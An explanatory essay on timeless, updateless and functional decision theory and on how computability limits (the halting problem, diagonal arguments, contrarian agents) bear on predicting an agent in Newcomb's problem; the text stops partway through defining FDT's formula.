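# Timeless and functional decision theory and the limits on an agent's computing power

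## What do these decision theories say, and what does "Turing-complete" mean?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The main theories agree about most everyday choices but disagree when someone has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction. A small family of theories developed since 2009 addresses these cases: timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). An agent that follows one of them treats its choice as the output of a procedure, and a good predictor as someone who has worked out that output.

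Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can and cannot compute, has firm results about what a program can determine about other programs and itself. These results raise the question of whether an agent able to run any program could follow TDT, UDT or FDT, or whether the theories only work for less powerful agents.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and it put the million in box B only if it forecast that she would one-box. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

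| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) has been right in 99% of its forecasts. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has played a thousand of these games without a mistake.

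Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by what it brings about. The table shows that taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did, so a follower of CDT takes both. The predictor usually foresees this, so she usually gets only $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by how good the news would be that one had done it. With a 99% accurate predictor, the news "I took only B" is worth $990,000 on average, and "I took both" is worth $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes only B. She would do the same with a far less accurate predictor, because with these payoffs taking only B is better by her reckoning whenever the forecasts are right more than 50.05% of the time.

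The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the same numbers as in the table above. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same, with the twin's choice in place of box B. A follower of CDT defects, because her choice has no effect on the other room and defecting pays $1,000 more either way, and her twin does the same. A follower of EDT cooperates, because her cooperation is good evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

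Although EDT has looked more profitable so far, it counts every correlation, including worthless ones. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives cancer to 99% of those who have it. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and staying free of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Refraining cannot remove the lesion, so a follower of CDT smokes. A follower of EDT gives up the $1,000 because smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion. Defenders of EDT have versions that recommend smoking, but those versions also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

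### Choosing the output of a procedure

An agent who follows TDT, UDT or FDT takes one box and smokes, both for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The function is her whole procedure for getting from beliefs and goals to an action. Her twin runs the same function, and a good predictor has a model of her that amounts to running it too. So when she imagines defecting, she imagines the function returning "defect" everywhere it is computed, including by her twin. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the predictor's model of her also took both and that the predictor therefore left the opaque box empty. The lesion contains no model of her, so her chance of cancer is the same whether she imagines smoking or refraining, and she smokes.

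Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will almost certainly show 7336 too, although neither display causes the other. The calculators may differ inside, and one may malfunction, but as long as both work they must agree, because the sum has only one answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that the behaviour of two physical systems depends on the same function because both compute it.

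Yudkowsky had talked about TDT for some time without publishing it, and Wei Dai grew impatient and set out his own version on the forum LessWrong. According to LessWrong's reference entry *updateless decision theory*, Dai meant it as something like a guess about what TDT was. Yudkowsky's long paper followed a year later. In it, he takes the causal diagrams that followers of CDT use and adds the outputs of abstract computations, so that one diagram can show an agent and her predictor depending on the same result.

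*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) instead treats the agent as a program S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and observations and returns a string Y, its decision. The world is another program that calls S. Every program that calls S on X receives the same Y, and so does every program that calls S′ on X, where S′ is written differently but always gives the same outputs as S. The agent works out these consequences for each possible Y and returns the Y whose consequences it prefers.

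An "updateless" agent doesn't begin by discarding the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai's example is known as counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the coin lands heads. An agent that considered only the world it is in would see paying as a loss. Dai's agent pays because it still counts both branches. If the predictor makes no errors, a program that pays ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while a program that refuses ends up with $100 either way.

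*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT, the latest of the three theories, as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. The differences between them matter a good deal in cases like the mugging but much less for questions about computing power, because in all three the agent reasons about the output of its own procedure and about whatever else computes or predicts that output. "Reflective decision theory" is a convenient name for the whole family, but the phrase also has an older, narrower use. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *reflective decision theory* ties it to agents that can rewrite their own code and would need a decision theory they would not choose to replace.

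### Machines, halting and oracles

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936 to define exactly what it means to work something out by rule. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules specifies, for each state and each symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that starts on a blank tape. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1, so it prints 010101 and continues the pattern forever.

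That machine does one job, but Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it step by step. A computer or programming language is Turing-complete if it can do what the universal machine does, so it can run any program given enough time and memory. Nearly every programming language in ordinary use is Turing-complete.

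"With enough time and memory" involves two large idealisations. The tape never runs out, and a function counts as computable however long it takes to compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. The idealisation is useful mainly for negative results, because if a machine with endless tape cannot do something, adding memory to a real computer won't make it possible.

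A system that can run any program can also run programs that never stop. Some programs, such as one that adds two numbers, halt on every input. Others search for something and halt only if they find it. For example, a program might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If no such number exists, the program runs for ever. Someone watching it could see it halt, but could never learn by watching alone that it never will. A language designer can rule out endless programs by allowing only loops with a limit set in advance, but the language is then no longer Turing-complete and can't express some programs that always halt.

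It would be convenient to have a program that inspects other programs and reports, always correctly, whether they halt. This is the halting problem, and there is no such program. Strachey (1965) gave a very short proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had once explained a proof to him in a railway carriage and he had promptly forgotten it, which left him with the uneasy feeling that it must be long. It takes three lines:

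1. Suppose a program T takes any program R and always answers correctly: "yes" if R halts, "no" if R runs for ever.
2. Write a program P that asks T about P itself, then loops for ever if the answer is "yes" and halts if the answer is "no".
3. Whatever T answers about P is wrong, so T cannot exist.

This is a diagonal argument, which defeats a general method by constructing a case that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of the result. If a predictor replaces T, P becomes a contrarian agent, who works out what the predictor will predict she does and then does something else.

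The theorem rules out any single method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it halts. A person or another program can still often prove whether a particular program halts. It is also possible to find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

Mathematicians can still ask what would follow if they had the answers. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Turing imagined a machine that can put questions to "a kind of oracle as it were". He said only that the oracle's nature is such that it "cannot be a machine". His oracle answered harder questions than halting, such as whether a given function takes the value zero infinitely often. The more familiar halting oracle answers only whether a given ordinary program halts.

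A machine with a halting oracle can decide whether any ordinary program halts, but it cannot decide in general whether programs that consult the same oracle halt. Turing proved the corresponding result for his own oracle machines by reusing his earlier diagonal argument. Each stronger oracle makes possible a stronger class of programs, with a harder halting problem.

### What "Turing-complete" applies to

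People sometimes ask whether an FDT agent "is Turing-complete", and taken literally the question is confused. Turing-completeness belongs to machines and languages. A program that reads a description of Newcomb's problem and prints "one box" is a single program, and it is no more Turing-complete than a program that adds two numbers. The machine that runs it may well be. (Interpreters are a special case. An interpreter is a program whose whole job is to run other programs, so it is a universal machine in software.)

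When people describe an agent as capable of universal computation, they mean that its program can include an interpreter and use it while working out its answer. Before choosing, the agent can run the predictor's program, its twin's program, or a copy of itself, and there is no general guarantee that any of these runs will finish.

Strictly speaking, no physical agent is in that situation, because every physical agent has finite memory and time. A deterministic machine with fixed memory and no outside input has finitely many configurations, so it must eventually halt or repeat one, and if it repeats one it will loop forever. A sufficiently large outside machine could therefore solve the halting problem for it in principle, by running it until it halts or repeats a configuration. But a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with more than 300,000 digits, so this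 method is hopeless in practice.

### Four senses of "bounded"

"Bounded" can mean at least four different things, and an argument that holds for one meaning can fail for another. The natural reply that theorems about unbounded machines aren't a problem for real agents, because real agents are bounded, therefore depends on which meaning is used.

- (a) The agent always halts. Example: a chess program that plays out every possible game before its first move, which will finish eventually, long after anyone cares.
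- (b) The agent has a fixed budget of steps. Example: a program that must answer within a million steps, and takes both boxes if it runs out.
- (c) The agent does not know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Example: someone who knows the rules of multiplication but has not multiplied two particular forty-digit numbers, and so is unsure of the product.
- (d) The agent is computationally weaker than its predictor. Example: a human being in front of Yudkowsky's superintelligence from another galaxy.

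An agent with a step budget and a default answer always halts, so sense (b) implies sense (a). The converse is false, because the chess program halts but could take any amount of time to do so.

Sense (c) is about knowledge, and it is much harder to escape. An agent free of this limit would be logically omniscient, meaning that it would know the result of every computation that finishes. A program with unlimited time can work through computations one by one and eventually reach any given result, but it never has all of them. Dai's theory includes this limit from the start. His agent is "not logically omniscient", so it has to form beliefs about what its own output would lead to. This condition is called logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty about facts that logic has already settled.

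Unlike the other senses, sense (d) describes a relation between two parties. An agent with unlimited time and memory is still weaker than a predictor with a halting oracle. Two agents limited to a million steps each have tight budgets, but neither is weaker than the other.

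## Can anything predict an agent that can run any program?

If the predictor is a program, an agent that can run any program can run the predictor and do the opposite of what it forecasts. So no program can correctly forecast every agent. It is much less clear that this undermines Newcomb's problem, which requires a good forecast of only one agent.

### The contrarian agent

Suppose a program F reads the source code of any agent facing Newcomb's problem and always returns a forecast, either "one box" or "two boxes". A contrarian agent does the following:

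1. She writes out her own source code.
2. She runs F on that code.
3. If F returns "one box", she takes both boxes. If F returns "two boxes", she takes only box B.

A program can carry out step 1 without storing a full copy of itself, which would have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on. It can store a template with a gap in it and fill the gap with the template's own text in quotation marks, which produces the whole program. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that a programmer can do this in any Turing-complete language.

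Since F always returns a forecast, the contrarian agent always makes a choice, and F is always wrong about it. The argument uses no other fact about F, so no program that always returns a forecast is right about every agent that chooses. *Uncomputability and free will* (Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) gives a version that doesn't need the template. Its agent R receives a program p, uses the predictor to forecast what p does when given p, and returns the opposite. When R is given its own program, it does the opposite of what the predictor forecast for it, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is always right.

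A predictor that is allowed to run forever without answering can avoid ever being wrong. The simplest one runs the agent's program and reports what the agent chose. It is right about every agent that eventually chooses, and it never answers about the rest. But when a contrarian agent runs this predictor on herself, the predictor runs a copy of her, the copy runs the predictor again, and this repeats without end, so the predictor never produces the forecast it needs to fill the box.

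*Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) describes an agent like this, called Marion. Marion takes both boxes if she predicts that box B is full, and only box B if she predicts that it is empty. If the predictor is exactly as good as she is, neither ever reaches an answer. Slimepriestess therefore adds a rule that Marion takes only box B if her reasoning would go on forever. A commenter objected that Marion cannot, in general, tell an endless loop from a very long finite one, although a time limit would work as an approximation.

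### Chance

A predictor might try to avoid being proved wrong by forecasting probabilities. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Newcomb's Problem* proposes that the agent do X if and only if the predictor gives X a probability below 50%. If the forecast is 30%, the agent certainly does X, and if it is 70%, she certainly doesn't. The forecast is always off by at least 50 percentage points.

The philosopher Michael Scriven had suggested a gentler rule decades earlier. According to Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, an agent who is expected to choose a certain way r% of the time can choose that way (100 − r)% of the time instead. This has a hole in it, because a forecast of 50% comes true. The LessWrong rule has no such hole, since it jumps straight from certainly doing X to certainly not doing it. (Reflective oracles get past the jump by answering at random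 in exactly this borderline case.)

The agent can also toss a coin to choose between the two options. This makes a yes-or-no forecast wrong half the time, less often than the contrarian agent does. Nozick's original version of the problem leaves box B empty for anyone who randomises. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds this unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

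The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a neater rule in his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. If the agent is going to take only box B with probability p, the predictor fills it with the same probability p. Her expected payoff is then

$1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p),

which is highest when p = 1, so tossing a coin gains her nothing. The rule has a cost, which Neal points out: the predictor can now be right as little as half the time.

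Some choices that seem random are perfectly predictable. Neal imagines someone who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know what she will do until she adds them up, but a predictor that has her number and knows her rule can add them up first and predict her choice.

### Some agent for every predictor, or one agent for all of them?

The diagonal argument starts with a predictor and builds an agent that this predictor fails to predict. It doesn't follow that some agent defeats every predictor. For any agent that eventually makes a choice in Newcomb's problem, either a program that always prints "one box" or a program that always prints "two boxes" predicts the choice correctly.

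That is a poor way to predict anyone, because nobody knows beforehand which program to trust. A more useful predictor runs the agent's program to the end and reports the result. It can predict even a contrarian agent built to falsify F's predictions, because her program stops after running F and reversing its answer. Scriven noticed a related limit on how many predictors an agent can falsify. If the predictors all disagree with each other, an agent with n alternatives can falsify at most n − 1 of them. With two alternatives, for example, she cannot falsify both of two predictors that disagree.

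A more flexible contrarian agent reads the code of whichever predictor she faces, runs it, and does the opposite of what it forecasts. This single program makes the forecast wrong for every predictor that is sure to return one about her. But against a predictor that runs her program and waits for it to finish, she never chooses, and never collects any money. An outside observer who isn't filling any boxes can also forecast each choice she does make, by running both programs and watching. If she has a deadline, some predictors will take too long for her to run, and she will have to choose without knowing the forecast.

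### Does Newcomb's problem assume a solution to the halting problem?

The LessWrong commenter with the 50% rule thinks that the usual statement of Newcomb's problem ignores the limits of computability. No program can predict every agent, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. If the agent and the predictor are both computable and Turing-complete, each can simulate the other, which leads to a contradiction. The commenter therefore argues that either the agent is not Turing-complete or the predictor is not computable.

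One reply is to give the agent a deadline. If she must choose within an hour, the predictor doesn't need to know whether her program would ever halt. It runs the program for as many steps as she could fit into an hour, and by then she has either chosen or run out of time. This accepts the commenter's first alternative, since an agent with an hour is bounded in senses (a) and (b). But it concedes little, because people who disagree about Newcomb's problem still disagree when the agent has a deadline.

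The predictor also has to forecast only this agent, whereas the halting theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. A program can describe the path of a falling stone, but predicting where the stone will land doesn't require solving the halting problem. In the usual story, the agent knows the predictor's track record but nothing about its code, so she can't run it. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor is allowed to be wrong 1% of the time, so it could mispredict a few contrarian agents who got hold of its code.

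A defender of the problem could go further and require much less accuracy. Neal argues that someone with enough money could build a real predictor today, using statistics about which groups of people tend to take one box. It would only have to be right a little more than 50.05% of the time for CDT and EDT to disagree. But this doesn't help FDT much. *Newcomb's Problem* imagines that people in brown shoes have always taken one box and that the predictor goes by shoes. The output of the agent's procedure then doesn't affect the forecast, and the post recommends taking both boxes. The reflective argument for taking one box needs a predictor that somehow works out what the agent's procedure returns, which may take a lot of computing.

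The remaining reply is to make the predictor stronger than any Turing machine. With a halting oracle, it can first check whether the agent's program ever makes a choice, and run the program only if it does. Such a predictor is right about every ordinary program, and no ordinary program can run the predictor and then do the opposite of what it predicts. But if the agent may use the same oracle, the diagonal argument works again, as Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth point out. The predictor therefore has to stay one level above its agents in computing power, so the agents are bounded in sense (d) even if they have unlimited time and memory.

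### A race between two programs

A deadline limits which predictors the contrarian agent can defy. Suppose, for illustration, that she must choose within 1,000,000 steps and takes both boxes if she runs out. Running another program takes her 10 steps for each step of that program, and writing out her own code and reversing the forecast take another 1,000 steps. If the predictor takes S steps to reach its forecast, she needs 10S + 1,000 steps, so she meets the deadline only if S is at most 99,900.

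| Predictor's method | Steps it takes | Steps she needs | Her choice | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for telltale phrases in her code | 50,000 | 501,000 | The opposite of the forecast | Wrong |
| Runs her program to the end | 10,000,000 | 100,001,000 | Both boxes, out of time | Right |
| Recognises a contrarian program, idles, then prints "two boxes" | 100,000 | 1,001,000 | Both boxes, out of time | Right |

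The predictor that runs her program also takes 10 steps to simulate each of hers. In its simulation, she spends a million steps on a simulation she cannot finish, then falls back on taking both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. The idling predictor takes far fewer steps, fewer even than she does. It wins because it runs for more steps than she can simulate and has information about what she does when she runs out of time. It would be useless against most other agents.

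These are counts of steps, and a predictor on a faster machine can take ten million steps before the agent takes a thousand. The predictor can therefore do more work than the agent and still fill the box in time.

None of this protects a predictor that has to reveal its forecast. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael considers a device that reads any prediction it receives and does the opposite. The device needs almost no computing power, yet even a predictor with unlimited knowledge and time can't give it a correct forecast. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't infer the forecast from box B because the box is opaque. Neal notes that if it were transparent, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking only box B when she saw it empty and both boxes when she saw it full.

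### Scriven's argument and the two time requirements

Philosophers were arguing about contrarian agents before Newcomb's problem appeared in print. Scriven called such a person "contrapredictive" if she values surprising the predictor more than the difference between her best and worst options. He also assumed that she chooses rationally, knows all the information the predictor is using, and can work out what it implies about her before she has to choose. If the information implied that she would pick a particular option, she would realise this and pick another. So the information implies either a false forecast or none.

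Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, for reasons unrelated to quantum randomness. He thought the same was true of computers, because they can easily be programmed to do the opposite of what is predicted.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson reply that the argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the agent can both have enough computing power. The predictor needs enough to do its job properly, because otherwise its failure shows only that this particular predictor was too weak. To succeed, the agent needs enough to repeat the predictor's calculation. But the amount each needs depends on how much computing the other does.

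Scriven assumed that both can finish at some pair of amounts. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. With the numbers above, a predictor that runs the agent's program needs at least 10 steps for each of hers, and she needs more than 10 for each of its steps. They can't both finish, because she would have to take more than 100 times as many steps as she took. The objection also applies to predictors that don't simulate the agent. If a predictor with perfect information and enough computing power finished its forecast, and the agent then finished copying and reversing it, an error-free calculation would have given the wrong answer.

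They think the premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough to finish" has two readings. The first is that against any given agent, some predictor can do enough, and against any given predictor, some agent can do enough. The second is that an agent and a predictor can both do enough against each other. The first is true, but the second doesn't follow from it.

Scriven could respond by removing all limits on the agent's computation. The agent would then delay her choice until she had either copied the forecast or discovered that the predictor couldn't finish one. Lewis and Richardson answer that if the agent can be unlimited, so can the predictor. If either the agent or the predictor finished, the other could eventually finish too, which is impossible, so both must calculate for ever. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. Anyone who works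 with Turing machines would accept that it is possible, but this doesn't help Scriven much, because an agent who calculates for ever never makes the choice that was supposed to be unpredictable.

### How much longer must the predictor take?

The physicist Seth Lloyd has a more general result about time. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers "deciders", programs that answer yes-or-no questions. Each has a time limit T, which depends on the length of its code and of the question, and silence at the deadline counts as "no". It is easy to write a program that forecasts all of them, since it can run each decider until its time is up. Lloyd proves that no program can always do this within the time limit T itself:

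1. Suppose f can forecast the answer of any decider d to any question k within the limit.
2. Number the deciders and the questions. Let g answer question k with the opposite of f's forecast for decider k on question k.
3. If f keeps to the limit, so does g, and therefore g is one of the deciders and has a number.
4. Put to g the question with its own number. It gives the opposite of f's forecast for g, so f is wrong.

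The method comes from Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who showed in 1965 that some problems need more time than others. They also showed that a program can compute g in time proportional to T², so a predictor with sufficiently more time than its agents can predict all of them correctly.

The result is that any general method must *sometimes* take longer than the decider. Lloyd also writes that predicting people's decisions takes at least as much effort "on average" as making them, but the proof doesn't establish this, and he gives a counterexample himself. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as she knew he would.

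It is an open question whether such shortcuts are rare. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture but could not establish that a universal machine can reproduce the outputs of most programs only by some form of step-by-step simulation, however long it takes. If the conjecture is true, an accurate predictor will usually contain something much like a running copy of the agent. That would help TDT and FDT, which treat a good predictor this way.

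### Limits without Turing machines

The physicist David Wolpert found limits on prediction that don't depend on computing power. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device", and compares the resulting impossibility theorems to the halting theorem. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) gives a simpler version. An inference device has a setup, which includes the question it is considering, and gives a yes-or-no answer. It infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

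Every device fails to infer something. If a device is asked "Will your answer to this question be no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Adding a second device for the questions the first gets wrong, and an overseer to choose between them, doesn't help, because the three together form one device with an impossible question of its own.

Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot infer each other if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob will answer "no". Their answers match if Bob is right and differ if Alice is right, so at least one of them is wrong. The result holds even in a finite universe and even if Alice and Bob have oracles.

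The theorem still allows Bob to infer Alice, provided that she can't also infer him. Newcomb's problem is one-sided in the same way, since the predictor can forecast the agent but not the reverse. The theorem also rules out any guarantee that two equals will predict each other correctly on every question. But two programs that aren't trying to spoil each other's forecasts can sometimes both be right, for example by proving facts about each other's code.

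Wolpert and Gregory Benford, a physicist who had worked with Newcomb, later applied the same kind of mathematics to Newcomb's problem. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), they state that the fallibility of prediction doesn't resolve the paradox, and argue that the problem conflates two games. In one, the predictor fixes how its forecast depends on the agent's choice, and the agent should take one box. In the other, the agent fixes her choice independently of the forecast, and she should take both.

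The two games conflict as soon as the predictor is any good. Suppose it is right with probability α whichever option she takes, and that she sometimes takes each. If her choice is independent of the forecast, then the odds that she takes both boxes must be the same after either forecast. This requires

α/(1 − α) = (1 − α)/α,

which is true only when α is one half. The conflict is there at 51% accuracy as well as at 100%, so Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of perfect prediction a red herring.

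Neal objects that only one of these games is Newcomb's problem. If forecasts were independent of choices, the predictor would have no skill, and its skill defines the problem. Followers of CDT need only the weaker claim that the choice doesn't *cause* the forecast, which is compatible with a strong correlation between them. This objection seems right, so the paradox remains. But the calculation does rule out stipulating both that the predictor is skilled and that the agent is free to make her choice statistically independent of its forecasts.

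### Why an agent might want to be predictable

A contrarian agent tries to prove the forecast wrong, even when doing so leaves her with no money. If the forecast is "two boxes", she takes only box B, which is empty. An agent who wants money should consider which predictors will pay her, since some pay only if they correctly predict that she will take one box.

A predictor like this is easy to write. It runs the agent's program for a million steps, then puts the million dollars in box B if the program has chosen to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. It always halts, without having to solve the halting problem or forecast every agent. It will sometimes leave the box empty for an agent that would have chosen only box B after more steps. But if the agent's program is deterministic and the predictor's copy is exact, it never fills the box for an agent that takes both.

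| Agent | When she finishes | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B without thinking | Within a few steps | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes without thinking | Within a few steps | $1,000 |
| Takes only box B after long thought | After 2,000,000 steps | $0 |
| Contrarian with no deadline | Long after the predictor has given up | $0 |

The contrarian agent has far more time than the predictor, and she eventually finds out what it did. By then the box is empty, because the copy of her was still running the predictor after a million steps. No deterministic agent can get $1,001,000 from this predictor. The best she can do is take one box, using reasoning short enough for the predictor to run to the end. Slimepriestess's Marion similarly gives up on the extra $1,000 and settles for the million.

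The agent who thought for two million steps also took only box B, but she got nothing because the predictor had stopped tracking her computation before she decided. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, an agent loses the million because she has enough computing power to work out what a weaker predictor will do.

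## Where do the theories themselves assume limited computing power?

TDT, UDT and FDT each have steps that depend on how much an agent can compute, though their founding papers contain few remarks about it. Some steps work only if the agent hasn't finished a certain computation, and others only if she is sure to finish one. This is easiest to see in TDT, because Yudkowsky introduces its main device with a multiplication that nobody has done.

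### Two calculators and an unknown product

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, will each multiply 678 by 987 and display the result at the same moment. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and knows that they work, but she hasn't done the multiplication. A trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, so she gives each a probability of 50%.

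Ordinary causal diagrams can't represent her beliefs. In such a diagram, two events that don't affect each other can be correlated only through shared causes. Once she knows those causes completely, learning about one event shouldn't change what she expects of the other. For example, suppose someone rolls a die, sends the result in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune, and has a helper in each place add a second roll to it. The two sums are correlated until she sees the number in the envelopes. With the calculators, she has already observed all the physical causes, but she still expects the displays to match.

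Yudkowsky brings this out with four bets:

| She wins if | Price | Prize | Her chance of winning | Chance if the displays were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $10 | 50% | 50% |
| Neptune shows 669168 | $1 | $10 | 50% | 50% |
| Both of these happen | $0.10 | $100 | 0% | 25% |
| At least one of these happens | $2 | $2.10 | 100% | 75% |

She should accept the first two bets and the last, and refuse the third. An observer who treated the displays as independent would value the third bet at $25, pay ten cents for it, and always lose. That observer would also value the last bet at about $1.58 and turn down a guaranteed profit.

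The solution is to add a node for the product, with an arrow to each display. The observer can learn the node's value only from something that computes the product, such as a third calculator or her own work with pencil and paper. The node represents the observer's uncertainty, which behaves as though the displays had a common cause. Yudkowsky denies that an abstract number physically acts on the displays.

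He regards probabilities for the results of calculations as a way to manage without logical omniscience. A logically omniscient observer would never be uncertain about such results, but, he writes, "we do not always have enough computing power to know what we believe." This is boundedness in sense (c). He doesn't explain where the probabilities come from, and suggests that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now.

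### When the agent can finish the computation

Suppose the observer now does the multiplication and gets 669186. The node then has that value with probability 1. The first bet is worth $10 to her and the second is worth nothing. She already knows what both displays will show, so seeing one gives her no new information about the other. The diagram is still accurate, but she no longer needs the extra node.

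Her choices can change too. To persuade sceptics that probabilities apply to arithmetic, Yudkowsky offers a choice of two gambles. In the first, the gambler dies if the product is 669186. In the second, she dies unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. He thinks a sensible bounded reasoner would choose the first, because it seems to carry a 50% chance of death, compared with nearly 94% for the second. He tossed a coin to decide which number to use in the first gamble, and it happened to be the correct product, so anyone who follows this advice dies. The advice was still good for someone who couldn't calculate the product, but someone who could would choose the second gamble.

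A variant of Newcomb's problem by Martin Gardner, which Yudkowsky discusses, also relies on the agent's limited computing power. Box B is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large whole number on it. The agent receives the million if the number is prime, and the predictor chose a prime only if it forecast that she would take just that box. Gardner stipulates that she has no calculator or other way to test whether the number is prime, so she cannot find out before choosing whether she has won the million. In the original problem, she cannot find out because the box is opaque.

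In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is Andy, a human mind running on a computer. The predictor copies him at 7 a.m., runs the copy in an identical environment, and fills the box according to what the copy does. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. TDT's important node stands for the output of Andy's computation, with arrows to both the copy and the real Andy. An outside observer who lacks the computing power to run Andy needs this node, just as someone who can't work out a product needs a node for its unknown value. With a big enough computer, the observer could run Andy and do without the node.

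TDT tells Andy to compare the possible outputs of the computation he is now carrying out and return the best one. He can't find out his output by running himself, because that run would include another run of himself, and so on without end. Neither a faster machine nor unlimited time would help.

Yudkowsky uses the same kind of node for two different kinds of ignorance. The observer doesn't know the product because she hasn't calculated it, whereas Andy doesn't know his decision because he is still making it. TDT depends on the second kind. Andy's computation is deterministic, so only one option is logically possible, and he can compare the options only because he doesn't know which one that is. According to Yudkowsky, a follower of CDT in Andy's place imagines something worse, a world where she and her exact copy choose differently, which she can already see is impossible. Followers of TDT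 imagine "impossible worlds they do not know to be impossible." They may even have a good guess about what they will do, as long as they allow a tiny chance that further thought will change it.

An agent able to run any program can therefore still use TDT, but a logically omniscient agent can't, because she would see that all her options but one involve a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, she could no longer say what would happen if she took any of the others.

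Many agents fall between these two, and Yudkowsky gives a reason to worry about them. The mathematician Gauss is supposed to have added up the numbers from 1 to 100 as a schoolboy without doing the additions one by one, and a predictor might use a similar shortcut to forecast Andy's choice. For example, it could ignore the colour of the walls, which won't affect what he chooses. But if there is a shortcut to Andy's decision, Andy might find it too. He would then know what he was going to do before he had finished comparing his options. This concern is more pressing for agents who can prove theorems about their own code.

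Timeless decision theory (TDT) also excludes, by definition, agents whose programs never finish running. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by X", from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which he says has "a single fixed output". A program that runs forever has no output, and the node that represents the computation in TDT has no value for that case.

The other assumption is that the consequences of everything else in the diagram are obvious to the agent. Yudkowsky admits that these diagrams are poorly suited to uncertainty about proofs. If A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, then anyone certain of A should be certain of D, and the diagram doesn't represent the work of deriving D from A. He calls his own treatment of imperfect predictors "somewhat ad-hoc". The agent is therefore bounded in an odd way, since it is ignorant only of the computations that have their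 own nodes.

### FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT with a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a in A that maximises E( V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) )

- A is a finite set of actions, and x is what the agent has observed.
- P gives her probabilities, including probabilities for the outputs of mathematical functions. It contains a variable for 6288 + 1048, for example, which "hopefully" has most of its probability on 7336.
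- G is a graph that shows which variables depend on which others, whether the dependence is causal or logical.
- V is how much she values the outcome, and E is the average of V according to her probabilities.
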